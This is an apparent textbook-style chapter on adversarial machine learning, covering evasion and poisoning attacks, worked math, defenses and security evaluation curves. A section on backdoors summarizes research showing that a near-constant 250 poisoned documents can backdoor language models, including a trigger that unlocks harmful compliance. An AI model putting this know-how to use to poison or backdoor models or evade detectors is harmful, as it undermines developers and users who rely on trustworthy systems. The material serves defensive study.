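An example with two features, a and b, shows the difference. Let the score be g(x) = 3a + 4b − 5 and let the malicious sample be at (3, 4), where the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere and has length 5, so moving one unit of straight-line distance directly against it lowers the score by 5. The boundary is therefore 20/5 = 4 units away.

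The minimum-distance attacker moves the sample 4 units to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 0, and then slightly further. A maximum-confidence attacker with a budget of 5 moves it to (0, 0), where the score is −5. With a budget of 3, that attacker can lower the score only to 5, so the detector still catches the sample.

Now suppose the attacker calculated all this on a surrogate, and the real score is 3a + 4b − 3. The detector blocks the minimum-distance sample, which scores about 2, but lets through the maximum-confidence sample, which scores −3. The same happens if the attacker knows the classifier exactly but the defender starts to block everything that scores above −1.

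Maximum confidence therefore suits a malware writer who works with a surrogate, has few attempts, or expects the defender to adjust the detector, provided that further changes within the budget do the attacker little harm. A few more unused keywords in a PDF file, for example, probably don't matter. Minimum distance suits an attacker who loses something with each change and can check the result, like the spammer of Dalvi and colleagues. In the share tip, such a spammer would stop at two changes, while a maximum-confidence spammer with a budget of three would use them all.

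Minimum distance also suits researchers who want to know how sensitive a classifier is, as Szegedy and colleagues did when they looked for the smallest changes that mislead deep networks. Attackers can also combine the two aims by minimizing the score plus a penalty for distance. If the penalty in the example is c times the squared distance, the best move is 5/(2c) units long. With c = 0.5, the attacker moves 5 units and reaches a score of −5, and with c = 0.625, the attacker moves 4 units and stops at the boundary. Biggio's course presents the two attacks as different points on this trade-off.

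In their survey, Biggio and Roli write that the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They point to work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who used high-confidence attacks to defeat several defences proposed against minimal changes. They also argue that minimum-distance attacks can support guarantees only about an average amount of change, whereas maximum-confidence attacks show how far performance can fall at each limit on the size of the change.

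The argument about averages seems too strong. A sample can evade a known classifier exactly when its minimum distance is within the attacker's budget. If the minimum distances for three malicious samples are 1, 4 and 7, two of them can evade the detector with a budget of 5, which the average of 4 doesn't show. The full set of distances is therefore enough to work out the detection rate at every budget, assuming that the attack found the minimum each time. The distances don't show how far below the threshold each sample could go with the rest of the budget. An attacker who is unsure where the boundary lies needs that margin, so a designer has to measure it to know how well the detector would resist such an attacker.

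## Poisoning attacks: altering the training data

Poisoning works only against a system that learns from data outsiders can supply. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the vulnerable systems are classifiers that keep learning while in use and those retrained on data collected during operation, especially when people label few or none of the new examples.

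### Dragging the mean of an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm at anything else. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a simple one. It calculates the mean of its training points and accepts a new point if it lies within a distance r of that mean. It then adds the accepted point to its training data, without anyone checking it, and updates the mean.

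Suppose the detector has learned from 100 points, and an attacker wants it to accept a malicious input that lies 2r from the mean. The mean has to move by r towards that input. The detector rejects any point further than r away, so the attacker's best choice is a point exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the malicious input. This moves the mean by r/101, or about 1% of r. The boundary moves with it, so the next attack point can lie slightly further out, and it moves the mean by r/102. After m attack points, the mean has moved by

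r · (1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/(100 + m)) ≈ r · ln(1 + m/100).

This equals r when m = 100(e − 1), or about 172 points. For each further r, the attacker needs about 2.7 times as many points as for the one before, because each new point has less effect as the collection grows. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to Nelson and Joseph (2006).

A detector that keeps all its old data also adapts slowly to legitimate changes, such as the shift from daytime to night-time network traffic, so designers often let old data drop out. If the detector gives every new point a fixed weight of 1/100, each attack point moves the mean by r/100, and the number of attack points needed for each further shift of the same size no longer grows.

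| Distance the mean has to move | Attack points needed, all data kept | Attack points needed, fixed window of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 172 | 100 |
| 2r | 639 | 200 |
| 3r | 1,909 | 300 |

Kloft and Laskov also tried a detector that discards the old point nearest to each new point it adds, which should keep the data diverse. In their simulations, the attack still progressed at a steady rate, and in data with many features it progressed faster than against the simple window.

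These counts assume that only the attacker sends data. If a fraction ν of the new points comes from the attacker, the harmless points keep pulling the mean back, and its expected shift never exceeds r · ν/(1 − ν). An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can therefore move the mean by only about 0.05r, however long the attack lasts, and needs half of the traffic to move it by r. This formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting all the harmless points. A detector whose mean has shifted will reject some of them, which weakens the pull but also produces false alarms. An operator can stop the learning when there are too many false alarms.

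### A problem in two levels

In this detector, the attacker can see where the next point should go. With most classifiers, the attacker has to work out what the learning algorithm would do with it. Biggio and Roli write this as one optimization problem inside another:

maximize L(D_val, w*) over all D_c′ in Φ(D_c), where w* minimizes ℒ(D_tr ∪ D_c′, w) over w.

The inner problem is ordinary training. The learner combines the training data D_tr with the attack points D_c′ and finds the weights w* that minimize ℒ, the loss plus the regularization term. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the attack points so that those weights do as badly as possible on D_val, a set of clean examples. The attack points affect the attacker's objective, L(D_val, w*), only through the weights. An attacker who lacks the real training data can collect similar data and split them into D_tr and D_val.

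This version of the problem is error-generic. In an error-specific attack, the attacker relabels the validation examples with the wrong labels they want the model to predict, such as 3 for every 8, and minimizes the loss on these labels.

Trial and error is slow because, for each step, the attacker would have to nudge each of a digit's 784 pixels separately and retrain the classifier every time to see the effect. A gradient would give the same information at once. By the chain rule, the gradient for an attack point x_c is the rate at which the trained weights change with x_c, multiplied by the rate at which the validation loss changes with the weights. (For some classifiers, such as support vector machines with kernels, x_c can also enter the validation loss directly, which adds a term.) The effect of the weights on the loss is easy to calculate, but the effect of x_c on the weights is hard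 because the weights come from an entire training run.

Biggio and Roli describe a common trick for avoiding the retraining. If training has reached a minimum of ℒ, the gradient of ℒ with respect to the weights is zero. It must be zero again after a tiny change to x_c and retraining, so the attacker can calculate how much the weights would change.

The mean is a convenient example, since the mean of 101 numbers is the w that minimizes ½ Σᵢ (w − xᵢ)². The optimality condition is Σᵢ (w − xᵢ) = 0. If the attacker controls one of the numbers and raises it by 1, the sum falls to −1, and w has to rise by 1/101 to bring it back to zero. In general,

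∂w*/∂x_c = −(∇²_w ℒ)⁻¹ ∇_{x_c} ∇_w ℒ.

The matrix ∇²_w ℒ describes how the gradient of ℒ changes with the weights, and the last factor describes how that gradient changes with the attack point. For the mean, these two terms are 101 and −1, which again gives 1/101.

### One digit among a hundred

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, by Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov, applied this idea in 2012. The attacker copies a training example from one class, gives it the other class's label and moves it step by step in the direction that most increases the loss on the validation set. After each step, the attacker updates the support vector machine and recalculates the gradient. The steps must be tiny because the gradient formula holds only while the same training examples determine the boundary. The attack stops when another step barely increases the loss.

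The three researchers tested linear support vector machines on pairs of handwritten digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each classifier learned from 100 images, and the attacker had another 500 for validation. In the runs the paper shows in detail, one added image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling an image without optimizing it did much less harm. The optimized images also made some visual sense. For instance, the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter, like that of a 1.

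A linear support vector machine is sensitive to a single point partly because each training example contributes αᵢyᵢxᵢ to the model's weights. Training caps αᵢ but not the size of xᵢ, so a point far from the others can have a large influence. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov therefore had to limit how far the attack point could move from the training data.

The experiment was small. One image in 100 is already about 1% of the data, and the results varied a lot between random samples when the researchers repeated the attack with more points. The attacker also knew the training data and chose the attack point's label. The researchers consider the need to control the label an important practical limitation. A spammer can send any email to a filter that learns from its users' decisions, but can't make those users mark it as legitimate. The SpamBayes attacks didn't need this control because correctly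 labelled spam served the attackers' purpose.

The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which gave it the Test of Time Award in 2022 for its influence over the decade after its publication. Much of the later research on poisoning starts from the same two-level problem.

### Running the training backwards

The optimality trick does not suit neural networks. Their training usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum, so the gradient isn't quite zero and the formula becomes unreliable. The matrix is also too large, because it has one row and one column for every weight. For a network with 450,000 weights, which is small by current standards, it would have more than 200 billion entries. Some methods avoid writing the matrix out, but they still require training to end close to a minimum.

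Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, a paper that Biggio and Roli co-wrote, replaced the minimum with a fixed number T of training steps:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇_w ℒ(w_t),

where η is the step size. Each step is an explicit formula, so the attacker can apply the chain rule to all of them in turn, from the last to the first, and add up the influence of x_c on each. This requires the weights at every step, and storing them all would take too much memory for a large network. The back-gradient method recovers them instead by undoing the training, adding back at each step what the learner had subtracted. Other researchers had invented the technique for tuning settings such as the strength of regularization.

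The training does not have to finish. Suppose a learner estimates the mean of the 101 numbers by moving 10% of the remaining distance towards it at each step. After 60 steps, raising the attacker's number by 1 has raised the estimate by 99.8% of 1/101, the increase it would cause if training finished. Muñoz-González and colleagues used 60 steps in their main experiments on digits and 80 to 200 on spam and malware.

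| Task and classifier | Training examples | Attack points | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, two linear classifiers | 100 | Up to 20 | Error rose to as much as 30% |
| Spam, neural network with 10 hidden units | 100 | Up to 20 | Error rose to as much as 25% |
| Ten digits, logistic regression | 1,000 | Up to 60 | Error almost doubled |
| 8s to be mistaken for 3s, logistic regression | 1,000 | Up to 40 | Error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50% |
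| Three digits, logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 | Error rose from 2% to 4.3% |
| Three digits, deep network | 1,000 | 10 | No significant increase |

The paper's title refers to deep learning, but the attack on the deep network in the last row failed. Muñoz-González and colleagues call this experiment a proof of concept and say that they haven't tested deep networks thoroughly. It shows that an attacker can calculate poisoning points for an entire deep network, though this is of little use if the points do no damage. The ten points made up less than 1% of the data, so a larger share might have worked.

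Poisoning points also transferred unevenly between classifiers. Points calculated on one linear classifier harmed the other about as much, and harmed the small neural network less but still noticeably. Points calculated on the network did much less harm to the linear classifiers. An attacker who doesn't know the learning algorithm therefore can't rely on a surrogate in this setting.

All this gives some reason to doubt that indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to cause as many errors as possible, is a practical threat to large systems. In these experiments, the attacker had to control several per cent of the training data to do serious damage, chose the labels, and had to retrain a model repeatedly. An owner who measures the error on clean test data can also easily notice a successful attack, because the error will rise, and may never deploy the model. These doubts are weaker for a small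 filter that retrains every week on incoming mail, as SpamBayes was assumed to do.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger, such as the mark in the earlier stop-sign example. Suppose a spammer gets several spam emails labelled "legitimate" into the training data of the filter that blocks the share tip, and each contains an invented trigger word, "quorvex". If the filter learns a weight of −7 for "quorvex", adding the word lowers the share tip's score from 6 to −1, and the email gets through. Nobody else uses the word, so the filter treats all other mail much as before, as long as the mislabelled emails are too few to shift its other weights. An ordinary test set won't reveal the problem, because none of its emails contain "quorvex".

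In the two-level problem, the validation set for this attack would contain correctly labeled ordinary emails and spam that contains "quorvex" but is labeled "legitimate". The attacker wants a low loss on both parts. The correct labels make this an integrity violation, since they represent the normal operation that the attacker wants to preserve. In practice, the attacker can often skip the optimization, because it is obvious which examples will teach a model to associate a word with a label.

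*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, by Cinà, Biggio, Roli and others, distinguishes backdoors from targeted poisoning. A targeted attacker wants the model to misclassify particular inputs without altering them at test time, as in the SpamBayes attack on a rival's bid. The attacker must know those inputs in advance, so the survey adds the test data to the list of things an attacker may or may not know, which it says earlier work had not made explicit. An attack built around one image can't be expected to work on other images of the same class.

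The survey also distinguishes three ways a victim can end up with a poisoned model. The victim may train from scratch on data from untrusted sources, download a pretrained network and adapt only its final layer, or, with little computing power, outsource the whole training process. When training is outsourced, the attacker controls every weight. The victim can then check the finished model only by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, and a good backdoor does not reduce that accuracy.

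### Removing poison and limiting its influence

Biggio and Roli argue that a poisoning point has to differ from the rest of the training data, since otherwise it would have no effect. Defenders can therefore treat poisoning points as outliers. They can find and remove them before training, which is called data sanitization, or use a learning algorithm on which a few outliers have little influence, which is called robust learning. For example, if four genuine readings are 9, 10, 10 and 11 and an attacker adds a reading of 40, the mean rises from 10 to 16, but the median is still 10.

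TRIM, which Matthew Jagielski, Alina Oprea, Biggio and others proposed in 2018, combines the two approaches. They designed it for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The designer assumes that n of the training examples are clean, and TRIM looks for the n examples and the weights that together give the lowest loss:

minimize ℒ(D_S, w) over all weights w and all sets S of n training examples.

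Trying every set would take too long, so TRIM proceeds by repetition:

1. Pick n examples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the model's error on every example, including those left out.
3. Keep the n examples with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
4. Repeat until the loss stops falling.

In the simplest case, the model predicts the same number every time, and fitting it means taking the mean. If n = 4 and TRIM starts with 9, 10, 11 and 40 from the five readings above, the mean is 17.5. The reading of 40 has an error of 22.5, while none of the others has an error above 8.5, so TRIM drops the 40. The new mean is 10, and the selection no longer changes.

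A more careful attacker would add a reading of 11. The four readings that fit together best are then 10, 10, 11 and 11, so TRIM may discard the clean 9 and give an estimate of 10.5. This is slightly worse than the plain mean of all five readings, 10.2. But the attacker has moved the estimate by only 0.5, whereas the reading of 40 would have moved an undefended mean by 6. TRIM limits the damage, but it doesn't reliably identify which readings came from the attacker, and it depends on the designer's guess about the number of clean examples.

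A gradual attack is harder to stop this way. The anomaly detector already sanitizes its data by rejecting every point further than r from its mean, and the attacker succeeds by adding points within that limit that gradually move it. TRIM would probably also do little against a backdoor in a large network. Such a network can learn the examples with the trigger as well as the clean ones, and their errors would then be too small for TRIM to identify them.

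### A constant number of documents

The experiments on spam and digits describe the attacker's capability as a share of the training data. Research on language models, which learn to generate text from large collections of documents, mostly did the same. One earlier study assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that is 260 million tokens, and the number grows with model size because developers train larger models on more text.

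In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents in the training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers trained every combination three times.

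Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a short trigger, and several hundred random tokens, in that order. The goal was for the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the generated text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

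The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings. They continued training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. As they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, to comply when a request contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples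 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. However, when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, that number ranged from 20 to 90, depending on the size of the step taken at each update.

In the anomaly detector, by contrast, an attacker with a small share of the traffic can never move the mean far, because every harmless point pulls it back. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they may do little to correct what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Whatever the reason, a designer who describes a backdoor attacker's capability as a percentage of the training data will overestimate how hard a large model is to attack.

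The conclusion that attacks become easier as models grow needs some qualification. The experiments covered simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as an agent acting maliciously only in certain situations, would need more examples. They also assume that the attacker gets every poisoned document into the training set. Documents that end in hundreds of random tokens look easy to filter out, although an attacker with another goal could write more natural ones.

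Most importantly, the study does not show that such a backdoor survives the further training that turns a language model into a product. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. To simulate safety training, the researchers taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English. With 100 such examples, the trigger worked less than 30% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo, and with 2,000 it almost never worked on Pythia. Other work they cite is less reassuring. In one study, a gibberish backdoor planted during pretraining survived later training, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. In another, backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but those researchers had not planted them during pretraining.

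## Measuring and improving security under attack

Designers can run evasion and poisoning attacks on their own classifiers before anybody else does. The results help them choose between classifiers and see whether a countermeasure works.

### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

Biggio and Roli describe two design cycles. In the reactive cycle, which image spam followed, an attacker studies a deployed classifier and finds a way to evade it. The designer examines the new attack samples and updates the classifier, usually by retraining it on them or by adding features that reveal the attack. Then the attacker studies the updated classifier, and the cycle repeats.

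The proactive cycle takes place before deployment. The designer identifies the most relevant attacks, simulates them, measures the damage, adds countermeasures where the damage is serious, and repeats the process. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* calls this a what-if analysis and claims only that attackers will need more time, skill and resources to find a weakness, so the classifier should stay secure for longer between updates.

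Biggio and Roli still recommend reactive defences, which they say are sometimes more convenient and effective than purely proactive ones. These include honeypots (deliberately vulnerable services that collect new spam and malware), frequent retraining, and expert checks of the classifier's decisions. Their advice seems right, because a simulation covers only attacks the designer has thought of.

### The 2014 evaluation procedure

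Ordinary test data come from the same source as the training data, so they contain no attacks on the new classifier. Biggio, Fumera and Roli's 2014 procedure creates data that do:

1. Describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and derive the best attack.
2. State how the attack changes the data, including the share of malicious samples and the fraction of each class that the attacker alters.
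3. Build training and test sets that match this description.
4. Train and test the classifier on these sets in the usual way.

The second step treats each class as a mixture of altered and unaltered samples:

p(x | y) = p(x | y, altered) · p(altered | y) + p(x | y, unaltered) · p(unaltered | y),

where y is the class. Suppose a filter catches 95% of ordinary spam and 40% of disguised spam, and spammers disguise 30% of their emails. The filter will then catch 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5% of all spam.

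Unaltered samples follow the original distribution. The distribution of altered samples rarely has a known formula, so the designer simulates the attack on real samples and draws from the results. To build a data set, the designer repeatedly picks a class, decides at random whether the sample will be altered, and draws a matching sample. If the attacker only attempts evasion, the training set does not change.

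### Security evaluation curves

The designer repeats the test with stronger and stronger attacks and plots the classifier's performance against attack strength. Biggio and Roli call this plot a security evaluation curve. For evasion, strength is how much the attacker may change each sample, and for poisoning it is the number or share of attack points in the training data. The curve starts with the ordinary test result at zero strength, and a slower fall from there indicates a more secure classifier.

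Biggio, Fumera and Roli drew such curves for eight spam filters. They used two learning algorithms, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000 in chronological order. The simulated spammer knew each filter's weights and could add or misspell a limited number of words in every spam email. They measured performance as, in effect, the average share of spam caught at thresholds that block between 0 and 10% of legitimate mail.

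Without an attack, the eight filters performed about equally well. Performance fell to zero for all of them once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words, but it fell much faster for some than for others. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength, an advantage that ordinary test results alone would not have shown.

In another of their experiments, the more accurate classifier was less secure. They trained an anomaly detector on the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in each of 20,000 packets of normal network traffic. The attacker inserted packets with the same byte frequencies as certain intrusions into the training data, so that the detector would later accept those intrusions. Shuffling the bytes of an intrusion produces such a packet and makes it harmless, so the operator has no obvious reason to discard it.

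The detector was an SVM with an RBF kernel, and the designer had to choose γ, which determines how quickly a training example's influence fades with distance. With no attack, γ = 0.5 worked slightly better than γ = 0.01, but it did worse once attack packets made up only about 1% of the training data. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until attack packets exceeded 30% of the data. The higher γ makes the detector form a separate peak around each training example, including the attacker's, and the detector accepts intrusions that lie on those peaks.

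When two curves cross like this, the choice depends on how strong the attacker is likely to be. If no attacker could supply 1% of the training traffic, γ = 0.5 would be better. The designer has to use the adversary model to judge the attacker's likely strength, since the curves only show what would happen at each strength.

The third experiment tested a common belief about systems that check both a face and a fingerprint, that an impostor would have to fake both. Using matching scores from 517 users, the researchers simulated a perfect fake by replacing one of the impostor's two scores with the real user's score. With the threshold set to accept 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors, the system accepted 10% of impostors with a perfect fake face and about 70% of those with a perfect fake fingerprint. Biggio, Fumera and Roli concede that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.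 But a designer who relies on the second check would need evidence that real fakes are considerably less accurate.

### How much damage a simulated attack proves

In the survey, Biggio and Roli write that attacks with perfect knowledge provide "empirical upper bounds on the performance degradation". This would be correct if the simulated attack always found the most damaging sample in the feasible set, because an attacker who knows less can't do more damage, but a gradient search can miss that sample.

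Suppose a malicious sample has one feature, with value 0, which the attacker may raise or lower by up to 3. The detector blocks every sample with a positive score.

| Feature value | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gradient descent moves the feature from 0 to 1, where the score is 1 and a small step in either direction would raise it. The search stops there, and the designer records that the detector caught the sample, even though an attacker who tried −3 would have evaded detection.

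A simulated attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, and the true worst-case curve may lie below the measured one. The measured curve was too high with the neural network for PDF files, until Biggio and colleagues added the density term to their attack, and with defences that obfuscated their gradients. Biggio and Roli write that their poisoning points end at "some local optima".

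For some classifiers the search is exact and the claim holds. The eight spam filters were linear, so their curves show the true worst case for a spammer limited to that number of words. For nonlinear classifiers, a guarantee requires a proof that no sample in the feasible set evades detection. Without such a proof, the designer can at least run several attacks from different starting points and count a sample as detected only if all of them fail.

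### Curves from minimum distances

Minimum-distance attacks also yield a complete curve, although Biggio and Roli object in the survey that such attacks support guarantees only about an average amount of change. If the smallest changes that get five malicious samples past a detector are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6, the detector catches four of the samples when changes are limited to 1, two when the limit is 2, one when it is 4, and none when it is 6.

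| Attacker's budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that can evade | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The detection rate stays constant between these budgets, so the table gives the complete security evaluation curve. One search per sample is enough to draw the curve, whereas a maximum-confidence attack needs a new search for every budget.

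Biggio and Roli later co-wrote *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021), which presents a minimum-distance attack and states that evaluating robustness "amounts to finding the minimum perturbation needed" for a misclassification. This is hard to reconcile with what they wrote in the survey.

*HO-FMN* (2024) describes their attack, which alternates between two steps. It starts from the original sample with no limit on the size of the change. One step moves the sample towards the region where the classifier errs, within the current limit. The other lowers the limit for as long as the classifier gets the sample wrong, so the search closes in on a small change that still causes an error.

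Pintor and colleagues report that their attack found smaller changes than earlier attacks, and found them faster, when size was measured by the number of changed features, the sum of the changes or the largest single change. For straight-line distance, the attack was about as good as the best existing ones. It is still a gradient search, so it can overlook a smaller change. If the last sample in the table could evade detection with a change of 3 instead of 6, the detection rate at a budget of 4 would be 0% instead of 20%.

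### Rejecting unfamiliar images

*Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2017) measured the security of iCub, a humanoid research robot that learns to recognise objects from a human teacher. The robot lacks the computing power to retrain a deep network whenever it sees something new, so a pretrained network turns each image into 4,096 features, and a simpler classifier that the robot can update quickly identifies the object from those features.

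The researchers used 100 images of each of 28 household objects, four each of seven types, such as four different cups. They also tested a smaller set with one object of each type. They compared a linear SVM, an SVM with an RBF kernel, and an RBF SVM that could reject an image. All three compute a score for each object and choose the object with the highest, but the third gives an answer only if that score is positive. An RBF SVM's scores fall as an image's features move away from the training examples. An image unlike any of those examples therefore tends to get negative scores for every object, and the robot can ask its teacher what it is.

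Suppose an attacker alters a picture of the detergent bottle so that it scores −0.2 for "cup", −0.5 for "detergent" and less for everything else. An ordinary RBF SVM outputs "cup", while the one with rejection rejects the picture. With a larger change, the attacker may raise the "cup" score to 0.4, and both SVMs output "cup". The designer could require a score of at least 0.5, but the robot would also reject an unaltered picture of a cup that scores 0.3.

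The two ordinary SVMs lost accuracy at similar rates as the attacker's budget grew. With rejection, accuracy fell more slowly in most tests, and the attacker had to change the images significantly more for a similar chance of success. A stricter threshold, which raised each classifier's rate of missing its own object by 5%, gave considerably more protection but caused more errors on unaltered images.

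Melis and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the SVM with rejection rose at first as the budget grew. Under the best possible attack, accuracy could never rise with the budget, because an attacker need not use all of it. Melis and colleagues suggest that slightly altered images ended up far from the training data, where the SVM rejected them. Some of the rise may also come from the scoring, if rejection counts as an error for an unaltered image but as a success for an altered one. The attack also seems to have ignored the defence, since it increased the difference between the objects' scores but its objective did not favour a positive score. An attacker who knew about the rejection rule might have done better, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit of rejection for small changes.

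At large budgets, rejection stopped helping because the network that supplies the features is unstable. Melis and colleagues changed images by a straight-line distance of 10, which is too little for a person to notice. Random changes of this size moved the features by 0.022 on average, while changes calculated by the attack moved them by 2.386, more than 100 times as far. With a big enough budget, the attacker can give a picture of detergent almost the same features as pictures of a cup, and no classifier that uses only those features can tell the two apart. Melis and colleagues conclude that rejection deals with images in regions without training data, but that fixing the remaining weakness requires a network with more stable features.

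### From a bounded attacker to a penalty on the weights

For a linear classifier, the designer can calculate how much damage a limited change to an input can do and penalize that damage during training. Let the score be g(x) = w·x + b, and let the correct class y be +1 or −1. An SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)), which is zero only if the example is on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of at least 1.

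An attacker who adds a change δ to the example changes its score by w·δ. If the size of δ is at most ε, the lowest value that the attacker can give to y·g is

y·g(x) − ε‖w‖*.

The dual norm, ‖w‖*, is the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of size 1, so it depends on how one measures the size of δ. The table uses the earlier detector, with weights 3 and 4, and ε = 0.5.

| Limit on the attacker | Best attack | Largest drop in score | Dual norm |
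|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes (ℓ₁) | Change only the feature with the largest weight | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | Largest absolute weight |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ₂) | Change the features in proportion to their weights | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | Length of w |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | Change both features by 0.5 | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 | Sum of the absolute weights |

If the designer trains against this attacker, the loss on each example becomes max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + ε‖w‖*). This resembles regularization, but the penalty is inside the maximum, so it has no effect on examples with a large enough margin.

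Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that regularized SVMs are equivalent to a form of robust optimization, in which one minimizes the loss under the worst allowed change to the data. The penalty moves outside the maximum if the attacker has one budget c to divide among all the training examples. Spending an amount e on an example raises its loss by at most e‖w‖*, so the total loss can rise by at most c‖w‖*. The attacker achieves this maximum by spending the whole budget on an example whose margin is already below 1. If no linear classifier can separate the two classes in the training data, every choice of weights leaves such an example, and

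worst-case total loss = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ)) + c‖w‖*.

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the weights. (The usual SVM penalizes the squared length of w, which leads to the same classifier for a suitable choice of constants.)

The formula overstates the damage when a classifier separates the training data with a margin, because the attacker has to use some of the budget before causing any loss. The shared budget is also a poor model of evasion, because a spammer can disguise every email.

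Three examples with margins y·g of 0, 2 and 5 have a total hinge loss of 1 without an attack. If the attacker can lower each margin by 2, the losses become 3, 1 and 0, a total of 4. If the attacker instead has a total reduction of 2 to share among the examples, the total loss is at most 3. Adding a penalty of 2 per example outside the maximum in the hinge loss gives 7, far more than the attacker can achieve. Ordinary regularization therefore doesn't calculate the damage from evasion exactly, but the designer can use the equivalence to choose a kind of penalty that suits the kind of attacker.

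The derivation also depends on the classifier being linear in the features the attacker changes. An RBF SVM is linear only in the space defined by its kernel, where changes to the original data have a more complicated effect. *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gives a counterexample to a theorem of Xu and colleagues that directly relates robustness in the original space to robustness in the kernel space. *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) extends the connection between robustness and regularization to models that predict structured outputs, for changes made to the features.

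### Evenly weighted features in an Android malware detector

A malware writer who wants to change as few features as possible is closest to the attacker in the first row of the table, so training should penalize the largest weight. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to DREBIN, the Android malware detector, in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* They trained a linear SVM as usual but kept every weight between a lower and an upper limit. This forces the classifier to spread its decision over many features, so an attacker gains little by changing any one of them. The second share-tip filter withstood two changes for the same reason.

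Their data contained 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. They kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features, trained each detector on 30,000 apps, and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared the capped SVM with DREBIN's ordinary SVM and with an average of 50 SVMs, each trained on random parts of the data and features, a method earlier researchers had proposed to even out the weights. They made the security evaluation part of the classifier's design by using it to choose the limits on the weights. For this, they simulated attacks of increasing strength and added one hundredth of the average detection rate under attack to the ordinary detection rate.

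The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM, 1 in the averaged SVM and 0.5 in the capped SVM. With thresholds that blocked 1% of harmless apps, an attacker with perfect knowledge reduced the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features, but had to change 15 to reduce the capped SVM's rate that far. Demontis and colleagues call this a roughly tenfold improvement, although 15 is only 7.5 times 2.

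The improvement caused little loss of accuracy. Without an attack, the averaged SVM did best and detected more than 96% of malware, and the capped SVM did only slightly worse than the ordinary one. Demontis and colleagues also tried a capped SVM that used only features from an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions, because an attacker can't easily remove those. It detected significantly less malware, so leaving out the features that are easier to manipulate reduced detection much more than the cap alone did.

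They also altered malware with DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises an app's code to protect it from copying. DexGuard's changes aren't tailored to the detector, and the detection rate never fell below 90%, even when DexGuard encrypted most of the code. Two changes chosen with knowledge of the weights lowered the ordinary SVM's detection rate more than DexGuard did. A designer who had tested DREBIN only with a tool of this kind would have greatly overestimated its security.

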